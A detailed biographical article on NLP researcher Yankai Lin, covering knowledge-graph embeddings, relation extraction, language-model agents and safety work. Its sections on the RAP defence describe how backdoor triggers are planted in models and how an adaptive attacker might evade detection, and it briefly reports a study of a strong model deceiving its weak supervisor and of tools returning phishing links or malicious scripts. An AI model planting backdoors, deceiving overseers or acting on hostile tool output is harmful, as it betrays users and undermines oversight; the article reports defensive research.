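# Yankai Lin: career and research from Tsinghua University to Renmin University of China

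## Education, posts and collaborators

Yankai Lin (林衍凯) is a computer scientist at Renmin University of China in Beijing who works on natural language processing, the part of computing that deals with human language. Lin earned a bachelor's degree in engineering at Tsinghua University in 2014 and a doctorate there in 2019, then worked as a senior researcher at Tencent WeChat before joining Renmin in 2022. These dates come from the author note in *A survey on large language model based autonomous agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which Lin co-wrote.

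Lin's first papers were about extracting facts from text and storing them in a form computers can use. Much of Lin's work since 2020 concerns pre-trained language models, neural networks that developers first train on large amounts of text and then adapt to particular tasks, often by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. More recently, Lin has worked on language-model agents, systems that use a language model to plan and take actions, such as calling a search tool, to complete a task. Lin has also worked on alignment, which means training models to behave in line with human intentions and values.

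### The sources, and a namesake

The public record of Lin's career is thin and mostly official, consisting of short author notes, a few university pages and long lists of papers. Lin's staff page at Renmin University of China has contact details and papers up to 2022. Lin's homepage, *Yankai Lin*, gives a job title and a list of 65 papers that stops in 2023. The ACL Anthology, an open archive of computational linguistics papers, lists later work on its author page *Yankai Lin*.

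None of this explains why Lin changed subject or employer, and no interview or memoir in which Lin gives the reasons has turned up. An account of how one line of work led to the next therefore has to rest on the papers and their author lists. Author lists are weak evidence for some purposes, because they don't show who had the idea, who paid for the computing or how closely the coauthors worked together.

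Another Yankai Lin works in control theory, the mathematics of steering dynamic systems such as machines, and some databases mix up the two researchers. On the *Yankai Lin* page of dblp, a large computer science bibliography, a 2026 article on "secondary safety control" by the control theorist, Michelle Chong and Carlos Murguia appears directly above a long article on how language models learn to use tools. dblp's editors state in a notice at the top that the page holds papers they have not yet assigned to a person, so its running totals of 109 conference papers and 12 journal articles count both people. The confusion could mislead anyone looking for work on AI safety, because several of the control theorist's titles contain the word "safety". Those papers are about controllers for dynamic systems and are easiest to identify by their co-authors (Chong, Murguia, Iman Shames and Dragan Nesic).

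### Tsinghua University, to 2019

Lin went straight from a bachelor's degree into a doctorate in Tsinghua's computer science department in 2014, under Maosong Sun and Zhiyuan Liu. The university's language processing group, Tsinghua NLP, reported this in *我组博士生林衍凯获评2018年清华大学研究生“学术新秀”* (2018), a news item about a student prize.

The group was already large and well known. On its home page in 2018, Tsinghua NLP credited Sun with more than 400 papers, over 60 of them from the previous three years, and announced that one conference had accepted ten of the group's papers that year. Sun was also executive vice-dean of the university's institute for artificial intelligence and had led the team that built XuetangX, an online course platform. Liu, the younger of the two supervisors, was an associate professor. *Zhiyuan Liu*, a profile from Innovators Under 35, a prize for young researchers, describes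 his work on representation learning, which turns words, documents and stored knowledge into numbers that a neural network can work with.

Lin's doctoral subject, the representation, acquisition and use of knowledge, fell within that programme. Its first product was TransR, a 2015 method for representing the contents of a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples, each linking two entities by a named relation. Tsinghua NLP reported that by June 2018 Lin had published 11 papers at leading international conferences, six as first author, and that other researchers had cited Lin's work more than 500 times. The group called the work on knowledge representation among the most representative in its field. Lin was the group's own student, but the citation count gives some support to its assessment.

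In 2017, the search company Baidu named Lin one of ten Baidu Scholars worldwide. In 2018, Lin won Tsinghua's "academic rookie" prize, which goes to about ten graduate students a year.

The prize announcement also contains the closest thing on record to a statement of Lin's purpose. According to the group, Lin did not want to publish for the sake of publishing, wanted research to stay close to industry, and got the most personal satisfaction from seeing results used there. Lin went to work for Tencent a year later, possibly for this reason, though the remark does not mention a job.

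### Tencent WeChat, 2019 to 2022

Lin worked with the AI team at WeChat, Tencent's messaging and social media app. The two senior colleagues from the team who appear most often on Lin's papers are Jie Zhou and Peng Li. Tencent has published little about the team, but it did publish a list of WeChat research topics for outside researchers, *2020 年腾讯微信犀牛鸟专项项目_研究课题* (2020). The topics include measuring where social pressure on the app comes from, predicting which events will catch on within a circle of users, and analysing very large networks of money flows. A section on recommendation lists explainable recommender systems first.

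Lin's publications from these years look quite different from the company's list. They are mostly general research on language: machine translation, reading comprehension that involves numbers, faster pre-trained models, and relation extraction, which means identifying how two named entities in a text are related. Some papers cover neural networks for graphs, which is closer to the company's list, but nothing in their titles links them to WeChat's own data. Judging by these papers, the move to a company did not much change the kind of research Lin did, though Lin may also have done product work that was never published. Lin's homepage lists 22 papers for 2020 and 2021, compared with 14 for 2015 to 2018.

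### Renmin University, from 2022

Renmin opened the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in April 2019, three years before Lin arrived, and admitted its first students in 2020. The school's money came largely from one alumnus, Zhang Lei, founder of the investment firm Hillhouse (Gaoling in Chinese). Zhang promised 300 million yuan in 2018 for the fund that supports the school and a sister institute, and 160 million had arrived by the end of 2025, according to a report by the university's education foundation (中国人民大学教育基金会, *高瓴高礼教育发展基金项目执行报告*). The school had 25 full-time teachers and 623 students, 255 of them doctoral, according to the foundation's report on 2025. More than 30 per cent of the teachers had a background in industry, as Lin did.

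Ji-Rong Wen, whom Wang and colleagues describe as the school's executive dean, has regularly co-written papers with Lin since Lin joined the school. Some of this work is by the school as a whole, such as the 2024 paper introducing YuLan, its open language model. dblp lists Lin and Wen among that paper's more than 30 authors. Both also co-wrote the 2025 paper on LLaDA, a model that produces text by filling in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right.

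Lin joined Renmin as a tenure-track assistant professor, meaning that the university would decide after some years whether to make the post permanent. In June 2026 Lin's homepage gave the title "Associate Professor (Tenure Track)", which does not mean that Lin has tenure. The date of the change is not public, and it may not have been an ordinary promotion. The school has reformed its tenure system, and the foundation counts 11 teachers still on the tenure track, all of them associate professors, so the school no longer seems to have tenure-track assistant professors. Lin could have received the new title simply because the grades changed. This is a guess, because the foundation does not name the 11 teachers, but it would explain why the homepage combines "associate professor" with "tenure track".

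Two other distinctions are not confirmed by any official or university page that names Lin: a natural science award from China's Ministry of Education, and service as an area chair, a senior role overseeing the reviewing of a batch of conference papers. The ministry does give such an award. *MOE Higher Education Outstanding Scientific Research Output Award (Science and Technology)*, an entry in the records of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives its full name and confirms that it has a first class in natural science, but does not establish who shared in it. Both distinctions are plausible for someone with this publication record, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the two student honours.

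### Collaborations that outlasted a move

Lin changed institution twice and kept publishing with most of the earlier collaborators after each move. The table, based on the publication list on Lin's homepage, shows the number of Lin's papers in each period and how many were co-authored with the Tsinghua supervisors or the two WeChat colleagues.

| Years | Papers listed | With Liu or Maosong Sun | With Peng Li | With Jie Zhou |
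|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020–2021 | 22 | 13 | 21 | 20 |
| 2022 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 2023 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

While Lin worked at WeChat, more than half of the papers still had a Tsinghua supervisor as a coauthor, and many had coauthors from both places. The figures for 2022 and 2023 are weaker evidence of continued collaboration than they look, since a paper can appear a year or more after the work began, and some of these probably started before Lin left Tencent. Later papers show that Liu and Sun did keep working with Lin. *Yankai Lin* lists both as coauthors of a paper with Lin at a 2026 conference, eleven years after the three published TransR with two other authors.

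Jie Zhou's name also appears after the move, on several 2024 papers and on a 2025 paper by Wenkai Yang, Lin, Zhou and Wen. Jie Zhou is a very common name, however, and the later papers may not all involve the same person. Another 2025 paper with the name has around 80 authors. The evidence that it is the same person is strongest where the other authors match those from the WeChat years, as on the paper with Yang.

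Yang is the clearest example of a junior colleague who kept working with Lin through a change of employer. Yang's name first appears in 2021, on two papers about backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. One of the papers proposed a defence. Lin, Li, Zhou and Xu Sun (a different person from Maosong Sun) co-wrote both. Yang later worked with Lin at Renmin and was first author of the paper on weak-to-strong deception, the paper's term for a strong model misbehaving in cases within its knowledge but outside its weak supervisor's. dblp lists two versions: a 2024 preprint with five authors and a 2025 conference version with three more, including Wen.

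Shiqi Shen, then on WeChat's staff, is the second author of both versions. An author of the same name also co-wrote Lin's 2016 paper on selective attention, which gives less weight to misleading sentences in relation extraction. The ACL Anthology page *Shiqi Shen* lists that paper and two others, on machine translation and word alignment, all co-written with Maosong Sun. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) lists Shen in Tsinghua's computer science department, so Lin and this Shen were there at the same time.

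The two Shens are probably the same person. The site csauthors.net lists at least 33 papers from 2015 to 2025, including the deception paper, under a single record for *Shiqi Shen*. Their shared tie to Lin also suggests this, but hardly proves it. But databases of this kind sometimes merge people who share a name, as dblp's page for Lin shows, and no public biography of Shen connects the two posts. If they are the same person, Lin was working in 2024 with someone from Lin's student days at Tsinghua who had since joined Lin's former employer.

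Lin's position in author lists has changed along with Lin's posts. As a student, Lin was often first author, usually the person who did most of the work. In 2021, at WeChat, Lin was second on nine of 14 papers, most often behind a single lead author. By 2026, Lin was last on five of the eight papers in the ACL Anthology. In this field, the last author is commonly a senior researcher, and often also the corresponding author, who answers for the paper and in many cases supervised it. Author order is only a convention and cannot show how much Lin contributed to any one paper, but the pattern fits Lin's move from student to colleague to head of a group.

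## Knowledge graphs, relation extraction and model security, 2015 to 2022

At Tsinghua, Lin worked on two ways of adding missing facts to a knowledge graph. Knowledge graph completion infers them from the facts already stored, and relation extraction finds them in text. Lin was first author of a paper on each, TransR (2015) and selective attention (2016), and later co-wrote two papers that found that the usual tests for these tasks gave misleading scores. Lin worked on model security at WeChat, after turning to pre-trained language models.

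### TransR

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples (h, r, t), made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Steve Jobs, founded, Apple Inc.). One way to find missing triples is to give each entity and relation a vector, or list of numbers, and adjust the vectors until simple arithmetic separates true triples from false ones. TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues published in 2013, treats a relation as a step from one point to another, so h + r should lie near t if the triple is true. To complete (England, contains, ?), a program adds the vector for "contains" to the vector for England and looks for the entities nearest the result.

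The rule works well for relations that link each entity to only one other. But England contains many counties, and h + r is a single point, so training pulls the vectors for all the counties towards it. If the rule held exactly, Suffolk and Lancashire would have the same vector, and the model could not distinguish them in any other relation. TransH, a 2014 method, reduced this problem by projecting entities onto a different plane for each relation, but it kept entities and relations in one space.

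Lin, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Entity and Relation Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion*, went further. Their reasoning was that an entity has many aspects and each relation concerns only some of them. TransR therefore gives each relation a space of its own and a matrix, Mᵣ, that projects entities into it. The score of a triple is

‖hMᵣ + r − tMᵣ‖²

which is the squared distance between the point where the step lands and the projected tail. A low score means that the triple is probably true.

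A made-up example in two dimensions shows the difference. England is at (1, 2), Suffolk at (3, 1), Lancashire at (3, 5) and Dundee, which is in Scotland, at (4, 3). With these positions fixed, the best compromise for TransE is the step r = (2, 1), which lands at (3, 3), halfway between the two counties. The squared distance is 4 to each county and only 1 to Dundee, so TransE ranks the wrong answer first. TransR can use a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. This moves England to (1, 0), both counties to (3, 0) and Dundee to (4, 0). The step r = (2, 0) then lands exactly on the counties, at a squared distance of 1 from Dundee. Suffolk and Lancashire still have different vectors in the original space, so TransR can distinguish them for other relations.

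A knowledge graph contains no false triples to train on, so Lin and colleagues made some by replacing the head or tail of a true triple with another entity. Training then pushed the score of each true triple below that of its false counterpart by a set margin. They initialized TransR with trained TransE vectors and identity matrices, which leave vectors unchanged, so the model started out equivalent to TransE and diverged from it during training.

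For the main test, they hid one entity of a true triple and had the model rank every entity in the graph as a candidate. FB15K, drawn from the Freebase knowledge graph, has 14,951 entities and 1,345 relation types. WN18, drawn from the WordNet dictionary, has more entities but only 18 relation types.

| Method | FB15K: right answer in top ten | FB15K: mean rank | WN18: right answer in top ten | WN18: mean rank |
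|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 47.1% | 125 | 89.2% | 251 |
| TransH | 64.4% | 87 | 82.3% | 388 |
| TransR | 68.7% | 77 | 92.0% | 225 |

TransR's gain over TransE on FB15K is large, but a small part of it comes from a better method of choosing false triples, which TransH introduced. With the older method, TransR scored 65.5%. The TransE and TransH figures come from earlier papers rather than new runs.

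The results for different kinds of relation only partly fit the one-to-many argument. In finding the tail of a one-to-many relation, TransR raised the top-ten rate from 19.7% to 37.4%, but TransH reached 39.8%. TransR gained most on one-to-one relations, where the rate for finding the head rose from 43.7% to 78.8%, which crowding cannot explain. Lin and colleagues attributed this gain to more precise representations. The model's size may also have helped. With the 50-dimensional vectors used on FB15K, its matrices hold about 3.4 million numbers, more than four times as many as the entity vectors.

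The matrices made TransR slow. Training took about three hours, compared with five minutes for TransE and 30 for TransH. For another experiment, Lin and his colleagues built a smaller graph because using one with four million entities would have taken too long. TransR was also less accurate than an older neural network at classifying triples as true or false on FB13, a dense graph with 13 types of relation. TransR's accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 87.1% for the older network.

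### Checking the answers by hand

The FB15K test counts an answer as wrong if the triple is missing from the graph. This closed-world assumption is awkward for a task meant to find missing facts. Lv, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Knowledge Graph Completion*, measured its effect by having people check a sample of each model's first-choice answers. On one set of Freebase facts, TransE's first choice was right 15.2% of the time by the automatic test and 42.0% by the human check. On a set from Wikidata, the figures were 3.2% and 16.0%.

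The order of the models changed too. On the Wikidata set, KG-BERT, which uses a pre-trained language model, scored 11.9% in the automatic test against 18.3% for TuckER, an embedding method. In the human check, KG-BERT led with 35.5% against 33.0%. A language model's training text contains many true facts that the graph lacks, and the automatic test penalises the model for predicting them. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* raises the same concern about fairness. TransR's 2015 scores are probably too low, but Lv and colleagues did not retest it, so their results don't show how well its lead over TransE would have held up.

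They also built their own model, PKGC, which turns a triple into a sentence such as "Lebron James plays for Lakers" and trains a pre-trained language model to judge whether it is true. In the human check, PKGC's first choice was right 44.0% of the time on the Wikidata set, and 47.5% when the input included short definitions of the entities. Scoring every candidate with a language model was far too slow (KG-BERT needed nearly a month for one dataset), so PKGC still relied on an older method, TuckER, to draw up a shortlist first. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Xin Lv contributed the main idea and the code, and Lin and Yixin Cao took part in most of the discussions and made major revisions.

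With language models, this task no longer measures only inference from the graph, because a model may fill a gap by remembering the fact from its training text. *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links* (2023) raises this objection. Lv and colleagues had already found some support for it: PKGC was more accurate on pairs of entities that appeared together in more Wikipedia sentences. It also beat two embedding methods on pairs that never appeared together, which they took as a sign of reasoning. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, since a text can convey a fact without naming both entities in one sentence. A remembered fact is as good as an inferred one for someone who just wants the graph filled in, but a model can't remember facts that nobody has written down.

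Lin also co-wrote the 2018 paper on OpenKE with six others. OpenKE is an open toolkit for methods in the TransE family, and Lv and colleagues used it to run TransE. The same Tsinghua group released OpenNRE, a companion toolkit for relation extraction, in 2019, but Lin did not co-write the paper on it.

### Selective attention

Training a program to extract relations from text takes many labelled sentences, and labelling by hand is slow. In 2009, Mike Mintz and colleagues proposed distant supervision, which labels sentences automatically. If a knowledge graph records that Bill Gates founded Microsoft, the method applies the label "founder" to every sentence that mentions both. Many of these labels are wrong. *Neural Relation Extraction with Selective Attention over Instances* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a sentence linking Gates's turn to philanthropy with Microsoft's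 antitrust problems, which has nothing to do with founding the company.

Earlier work with neural networks dealt with this by keeping only the most promising sentence for each pair of entities and throwing the rest away. Lin and colleagues kept all of them and gave them different weights. A neural network first turns each sentence into a vector xᵢ. The model then scores how well the sentence matches a candidate relation:

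eᵢ = xᵢAr

Here r is a vector for the relation and A is a diagonal matrix that sets how much each coordinate counts. The model learns both in training. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Three sentences with scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model adds up the sentence vectors in these proportions and predicts the relation from the sum. The wrong labels aren't marked, so the model has to learn the weights from the same noisy data.

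The experiment used New York Times articles matched with Freebase. The training set had 522,611 sentences from 2005 and 2006, and the test set had 172,448 from 2007. For entity pairs that appeared in more than one sentence, Lin and his co-authors measured precision (the share of predictions that were right) among each model's 100, 200 and 300 most confident predictions. With the better of their two sentence encoders, average precision was 72.2% with attention, 68.7% when the model kept only the best sentence and 67.6% when it weighted all sentences equally. With the simpler encoder, the figures were 68.2%, 63.4% and 60.4%.

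The weights also look sensible in the paper's examples. For the birthplace of the tenor Ernst Haefliger, a sentence saying he was born in Davos got the highest weight, and one saying he died there got the lowest. When a pair appears in only one sentence, that sentence always gets a weight of 1 because there are no others to compare it with. This was true of about three-quarters of the pairs in the test data, though attention during training could still make the model better at judging them.

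### What human labels changed

The 2016 experiment also used distant supervision to label its test data, so the test labels contained the same kind of errors that the method was meant to overcome. For *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021), Gao, Han and colleagues, including Lin, had four annotators read each of 9,744 sentences from the New York Times test set. The automatic labels were wrong for about 53% of the entity pairs and missed about two-thirds of the facts that the annotators found.

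The 53% error rate applies only to a selected part of the test set. Gao and colleagues chose sentences that already had a relation label, plus the 5,000 unlabelled ones that a model rated most likely to express a relation, so mistakes were easier to find there than in the rest. *Active Testing* (2020) reports that the automatic labels had missed a relation in 35 of 400 randomly checked pairs, or 8.75%. It still reports a difference of more than 10% between automatic and human evaluation.

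Selective attention did fairly well in the human check. With the better 2016 encoder, it scored 56.8, against 52.9 for equal weights, on a measure that combines precision with the share of facts found (the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100). RESIDE, a 2018 system, had beaten it by 33.4 to 32.2 on the automatic labels but scored only 35.8 on the human ones. Selective attention had the highest score of any system tested that did not use a pre-trained model. On a second dataset, based on Wikipedia, it again improved on training with single sentences, but equal weights did slightly better. The check was not independent, since three of its authors had also written the 2016 paper.

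BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google, scored about 60 on the New York Times data when trained on single sentences, but only 51.2 with selective attention. Gao and colleagues suggest that BERT already handles noisy labels well and that training on groups of sentences makes such a large model harder to optimise. BERT also had its own weakness of producing facts that were true but not in the text. For example, it correctly identified Vienna as Arthur Schnitzler's birthplace, but from a sentence saying only that he wrote a story set there.

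Large language models can now extract relations from a written instruction and a few examples, which greatly reduces the need for huge sets of automatically labelled sentences. The Schnitzler error is still worth testing for, because these models store far more information about the world than BERT did.

### The turn to pre-trained models

The paper titles on Lin's homepage show a shift toward pre-trained models in 2021. None before that year contains "pre-trained" or "pre-training", but five of 14 do in 2021 and six of 16 in 2022. Some of this work continued the earlier research, such as ERICA, a method for improving how pre-trained models handle entities and relations. Other papers tried to reduce the computation needed to run the models. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at a conference in 2022, splits a trained model's feed-forward layers, where much of its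 factual knowledge is stored, into groups of parameters called experts. A small added component, the router, picks the experts to use for each input. The model kept over 95% of its performance while using 10% to 30% of the parameters in those layers, and using 25% halved the computation. Many large models now have experts built in from the start, and Lin returned to the subject in 2026 with Union-of-Experts, a design without a separate router.

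### RAP, a defence against backdoors

Most users of language models download one that somebody else has trained, and that person may have planted a backdoor in it. To do this, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word, to some of the training examples and changes their labels to the answer the attacker wants. For instance, a spammer who had supplied a company's spam filter could get any message through by including the trigger word.

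In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to catch such inputs while the model is in use. Wenkai Yang and the corresponding author, Xu Sun, were then at Peking University; Lin, Peng Li and Jie Zhou were at WeChat. In their scenario, the defender has the suspect model and a small set of clean examples but does not know the trigger. The defender must choose a label to protect, such as "not spam", but can repeat the procedure for each label.

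RAP exploits the fact that the attacked model learns to ignore the rest of the text whenever the trigger appears, because the attacker trains it to give the same answer every time. When Yang and colleagues put a trigger into strings of random words, the model gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time. A small change to a poisoned input should therefore hardly affect the model's confidence, while the same change to a clean input can lower it noticeably.

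The defender creates that small change in advance. RAP takes a rare word and adjusts only the model's vector for it, until adding the word to clean examples with the protected label lowers the model's confidence by at least a set amount, such as 0.1. An upper limit on the drop keeps the word from disrupting poisoned inputs as well. When a new input gets the protected label, RAP adds the word, runs the model again and measures the drop in confidence. If the drop is below a threshold, RAP rejects the input as poisoned.

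The threshold depends on how many false alarms the defender will accept. The defender measures the drop for every clean example with the protected label and sorts the drops from smallest to largest. To allow 1% false alarms with 1,000 examples, the defender sets the threshold at about the tenth-smallest drop. This method requires no poisoned examples.

Yang and colleagues tested RAP on BERT with three kinds of attack and five datasets, three of reviews and two of offensive posts. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, RAP wrongly rejected between 0.7% and 1.6% of clean test inputs. It let through at most 1.35% of poisoned inputs in 14 of the 15 combinations of attack and dataset. It let through 9.67% in the other, in which the attack altered only the trigger word's vector and the dataset was one of the two sets of offensive posts.

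Two earlier defences did much worse than RAP. ONION deletes words that look out of place, and it missed at least 93% of poisoned inputs when the trigger was a natural-sounding sentence. STRIP replaces some of the words several times and checks whether the answer stays the same. It missed between 1% and 88%. The tests put STRIP at a disadvantage because it was designed for inputs with several trigger words. With only one, STRIP often replaced the trigger itself. RAP also needs much less computation, since it runs the model twice per input, while ONION needs roughly one run per word.

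Backdoors can survive when a user fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean data. RAP still worked after such fine-tuning, missing between 0% and 8.9% of poisoned inputs. An attacker who knows about the defence is a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that such an attacker could train the model to be as steady on clean inputs as on poisoned ones, removing the difference RAP relies on, and left this for future work. They expected their analysis to extend to triggers that change from one input to the next, but did not test any.

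RAP was designed for classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. It does not carry over directly to chat models, which write free text and have no single label whose probability a defender could monitor. Agents can also do harm through their actions. Lin's later security papers deal with chat models and agents.

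## Work on language-model agents

Lin's first papers on agents appeared in 2023, the year after Lin moved to Renmin. Yujia Qin of Tsinghua led two of them, one on searching the web and one on calling other online services, and Lin had a supporting role in both. Lin's group at Renmin later studied questions of judgement, such as when an agent should refuse a request or leave a step to a person.

### Searching the web

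Many question-answering programs send the user's question to a search engine once and write an answer from the results, whereas a person with a hard question searches several times, opens a few pages and changes the query along the way. In 2021, OpenAI trained WebGPT to search the way a person does, but kept the data and the model private. *WebCPM* (Qin, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open Chinese counterpart.

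Qin and colleagues built a text-only browser on the Bing search engine, with ten actions such as searching, opening a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. Paid annotators used it to answer questions adapted from the forum Reddit while the software recorded each step. The dataset has 5,500 questions, with an average of 22.9 actions each. They then fine-tuned models to copy the annotators' behaviour. One module chose the next action, another wrote the search queries and a third picked the passages to quote. A separate model wrote the answer. Its training data included irrelevant passages so that it would learn to ignore them.

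The best version used a Chinese model with 10 billion parameters. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than human-written ones 32.5% of the time. The rate fell to 25.5% when the passages came from a single search and rose to 45.5% when people had collected the passages. Better searching would have closed much of the gap with human-written answers but not all of it, since the rate includes ties and answers of equal quality would score above 50%.

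Lin is seventh of the 15 authors and one of three corresponding authors, with Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun. The acknowledgements list Lin among five people who advised the project and credit others with the data collection, experiments and writing.

### ToolLLM

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) set out in *ToolLLM* to teach an open model to use thousands of application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or services from another. Lin is again the seventh author, this time of 19, and again a corresponding author with Liu and Sun.

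Qin and colleagues began with 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. They removed those that were broken or slow or that returned poor results, which left 16,464, covering subjects such as weather, sport and shopping. They then showed ChatGPT the documentation for a few APIs at a time and had it write requests that would need them. Tools picked at random rarely fit into one sensible request, so they usually combined tools from the same category. Some requests were still somewhat contrived. For example, a sample request in their instructions to ChatGPT is for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel, from someone who wants to name a kitten after Kobe Bryant and throw it a party.

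ChatGPT also had to solve the requests by calling the real APIs. The usual method, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting along a single path, so one bad call can ruin the whole attempt. Qin and colleagues instead used a tree search, in which the model can abandon a step, go back and try another. The search follows one branch to its end before starting the next and stops at the first success. They kept only the 126,486 successful solutions and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 7B on them. They called the dataset ToolBench and the model ToolLLaMA.

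They used ChatGPT as the judge for two measures of success. The pass rate is the share of requests that a model completes within a limited number of steps. The win rate is how often the judge picks a model's solution over one that ChatGPT produced with ReAct. The judge's decisions matched those of human annotators 87.1% of the time on passes and 80.3% on wins. The table shows average pass rates.

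| Model | With ReAct | With tree search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0% | 66.7% |
| ChatGPT | 40.2% | 64.8% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5% | 43.1% |
| Claude 2 | 6.8% | 22.6% |

ToolLLaMA matched ChatGPT, which had produced its training data, but only with tree search. Tree search makes more calls to the model, which could explain some of its advantage. To check this, Qin and colleagues let ChatGPT repeat ReAct until it had cost as much as tree search. ChatGPT completed 44.5% of requests that way and 63.8% with tree search, so the extra calls don't explain all of the advantage.

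A model also passes if it tries every API, finds nothing useful and gives up, or if it declines a request that the judge considers impossible. The 66.7% therefore includes requests that were not fulfilled. The models in the table date from 2022 and 2023, and their ranking is now only of historical interest. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still lists *ToolLLM*'s collection of APIs among the standard resources.

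### A framework for agents

In August 2023, a month after *ToolLLM*, Wang and colleagues posted the first version of their survey of agents. All 13 authors were at the Gaoling School, and Lin and Xu Chen were the corresponding authors. The survey describes an agent as a language model with four modules: profile, memory, planning and action.

The profile sets the model's role, here a travel assistant for a family on a modest budget. It is usually a short text in the model's prompt. A designer can write it by hand, generate it with a language model or base it on data about real people. The last two methods are most useful for simulations that need many different agents.

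Memory has a short-term and a long-term part. Short-term memory is whatever is in the prompt, such as the request and the latest train times. Long-term memory is an outside store, which might hold notes from earlier trips. The agent can't fit all of them into the prompt, so it scores each note and retrieves the best:

score = α · recency + β · relevance + γ · importance

The weights α, β and γ set how much each quality counts. If the agent is choosing a restaurant and all three weights are 1, a year-old note about a child's nut allergy might score 0.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.0, and yesterday's chat about the weather 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2. The agent retrieves the allergy note, although it is much older.

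The planning module divides the job into steps, perhaps trains first, then a hotel, then restaurants. The action module turns the next step into an output, such as a call to a booking service. If the train is full, that result goes into memory and the agent can change the plan. The profile influences memory and planning, and all three influence the action.

The framework sorts existing systems and is not a tested design. It also has no module for deciding whether the agent should do a task or whether it should leave part of the task to someone else. Lin and several of his coauthors on the survey took up both questions in 2024.

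### When to call in a person

*Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed ReHAC, a method for learning which steps of a task a person should take over, so that they intervene only when necessary. Lin and Xu Chen were again the corresponding authors.

In ReHAC, a small language model (LLaMA-2 7B) looks at the steps so far and assigns the next one either to an agent, which runs on ChatGPT, or to a person. Feng and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on records of earlier tasks. The reward was

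R = T − λC

where T is the score on the task, C is the number of steps the person took and λ is the price of each. At λ = 0.08, handing over two steps pays off only if it raises the task score by more than 0.16.

Real people took part in the tests on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. ReHAC earned a higher reward than an agent prompted to decide for itself when to ask for help. It used about 30% more human steps than that agent at λ = 0.06 and about 20% fewer at λ = 0.1, so it relied on people less when the penalty for human steps (λ) was higher.

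Because people were expensive, the remaining experiments used GPT-4 in their place. At λ = 0.08, ReHAC assigned GPT-4 about 51% of the steps on HotpotQA, which is a lot for a system meant to need only occasional help, but only 4% on a set of database queries. The amount of human work the method saves therefore depends heavily on the task.

The method assumes that the person is better at the task than the agent. This was reasonable for the 2023 version of ChatGPT that Feng and colleagues used, but they expected that agents might overtake people. They also suggested that such collaboration could help keep far more capable agents in line with human interests. ReHAC offers little support for this suggestion, because T measures only success at the task, so training doesn't reward the agent for calling a person before a dangerous step that it can complete alone.

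### Aligning the use of tools

*Towards Tool Use Alignment of Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) dealt directly with dangerous requests. Lin was last author and the only corresponding author. Three of the six authors worked at Tencent, which helped fund the research.

The paper proposes that a model with tools should follow a principle called H2A, short for helpfulness, harmlessness and autonomy. A helpful model calls the right tools and gives an informative answer, for example by checking whether an email address is valid. A harmless model refuses requests such as finding someone's credit card number, and doesn't pass on dangerous material that a tool returns. Autonomy here means only that the model answers without a tool when it can answer correctly on its own, which saves time and money.

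To train models on all three, Chen and colleagues built a dataset called ToolAlign. Its first part has 40,000 ordinary requests from ToolBench, 2,841 examples for harmlessness and 3,881 for autonomy. About 2,000 of the harmlessness examples are unsafe requests. Half are ToolBench requests that ChatGPT altered, and the rest come from a collection of attacks on chatbots that Anthropic published. In the other 841, the request is harmless but a tool returns something harmful, such as a phishing link, a malicious script or a demand for a bank password. The autonomy examples are general questions from another dataset, which ChatGPT rewrote to look like ToolBench requests so that a model could not recognise them by length or format.

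The second part has 10,900 requests, each with a better and a worse response. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ToolLLaMA on the first part, then trained it on the second with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. In the table of results, the first column is an average over six groups of ordinary requests.

| Model | Ordinary requests passed | Harmful requests refused | Harmful tool results refused | Answered directly when no tool was needed |
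|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 32.7% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| ToolLLaMA, fine-tuned | 27.3% | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| ToolLLaMA, fine-tuned, then DPO | 49.8% | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 41.2% | 0% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 46.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 80.4% | 6.3% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 85.6% | 76.5% | 11% |

GPT-4o refused most harmful requests but let through nearly all the harmful tool results. Safety training for chat evidently carried over only partly to tool use. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this with a different test, in which models that obeyed rules for financial transactions in text broke them once they had tools.

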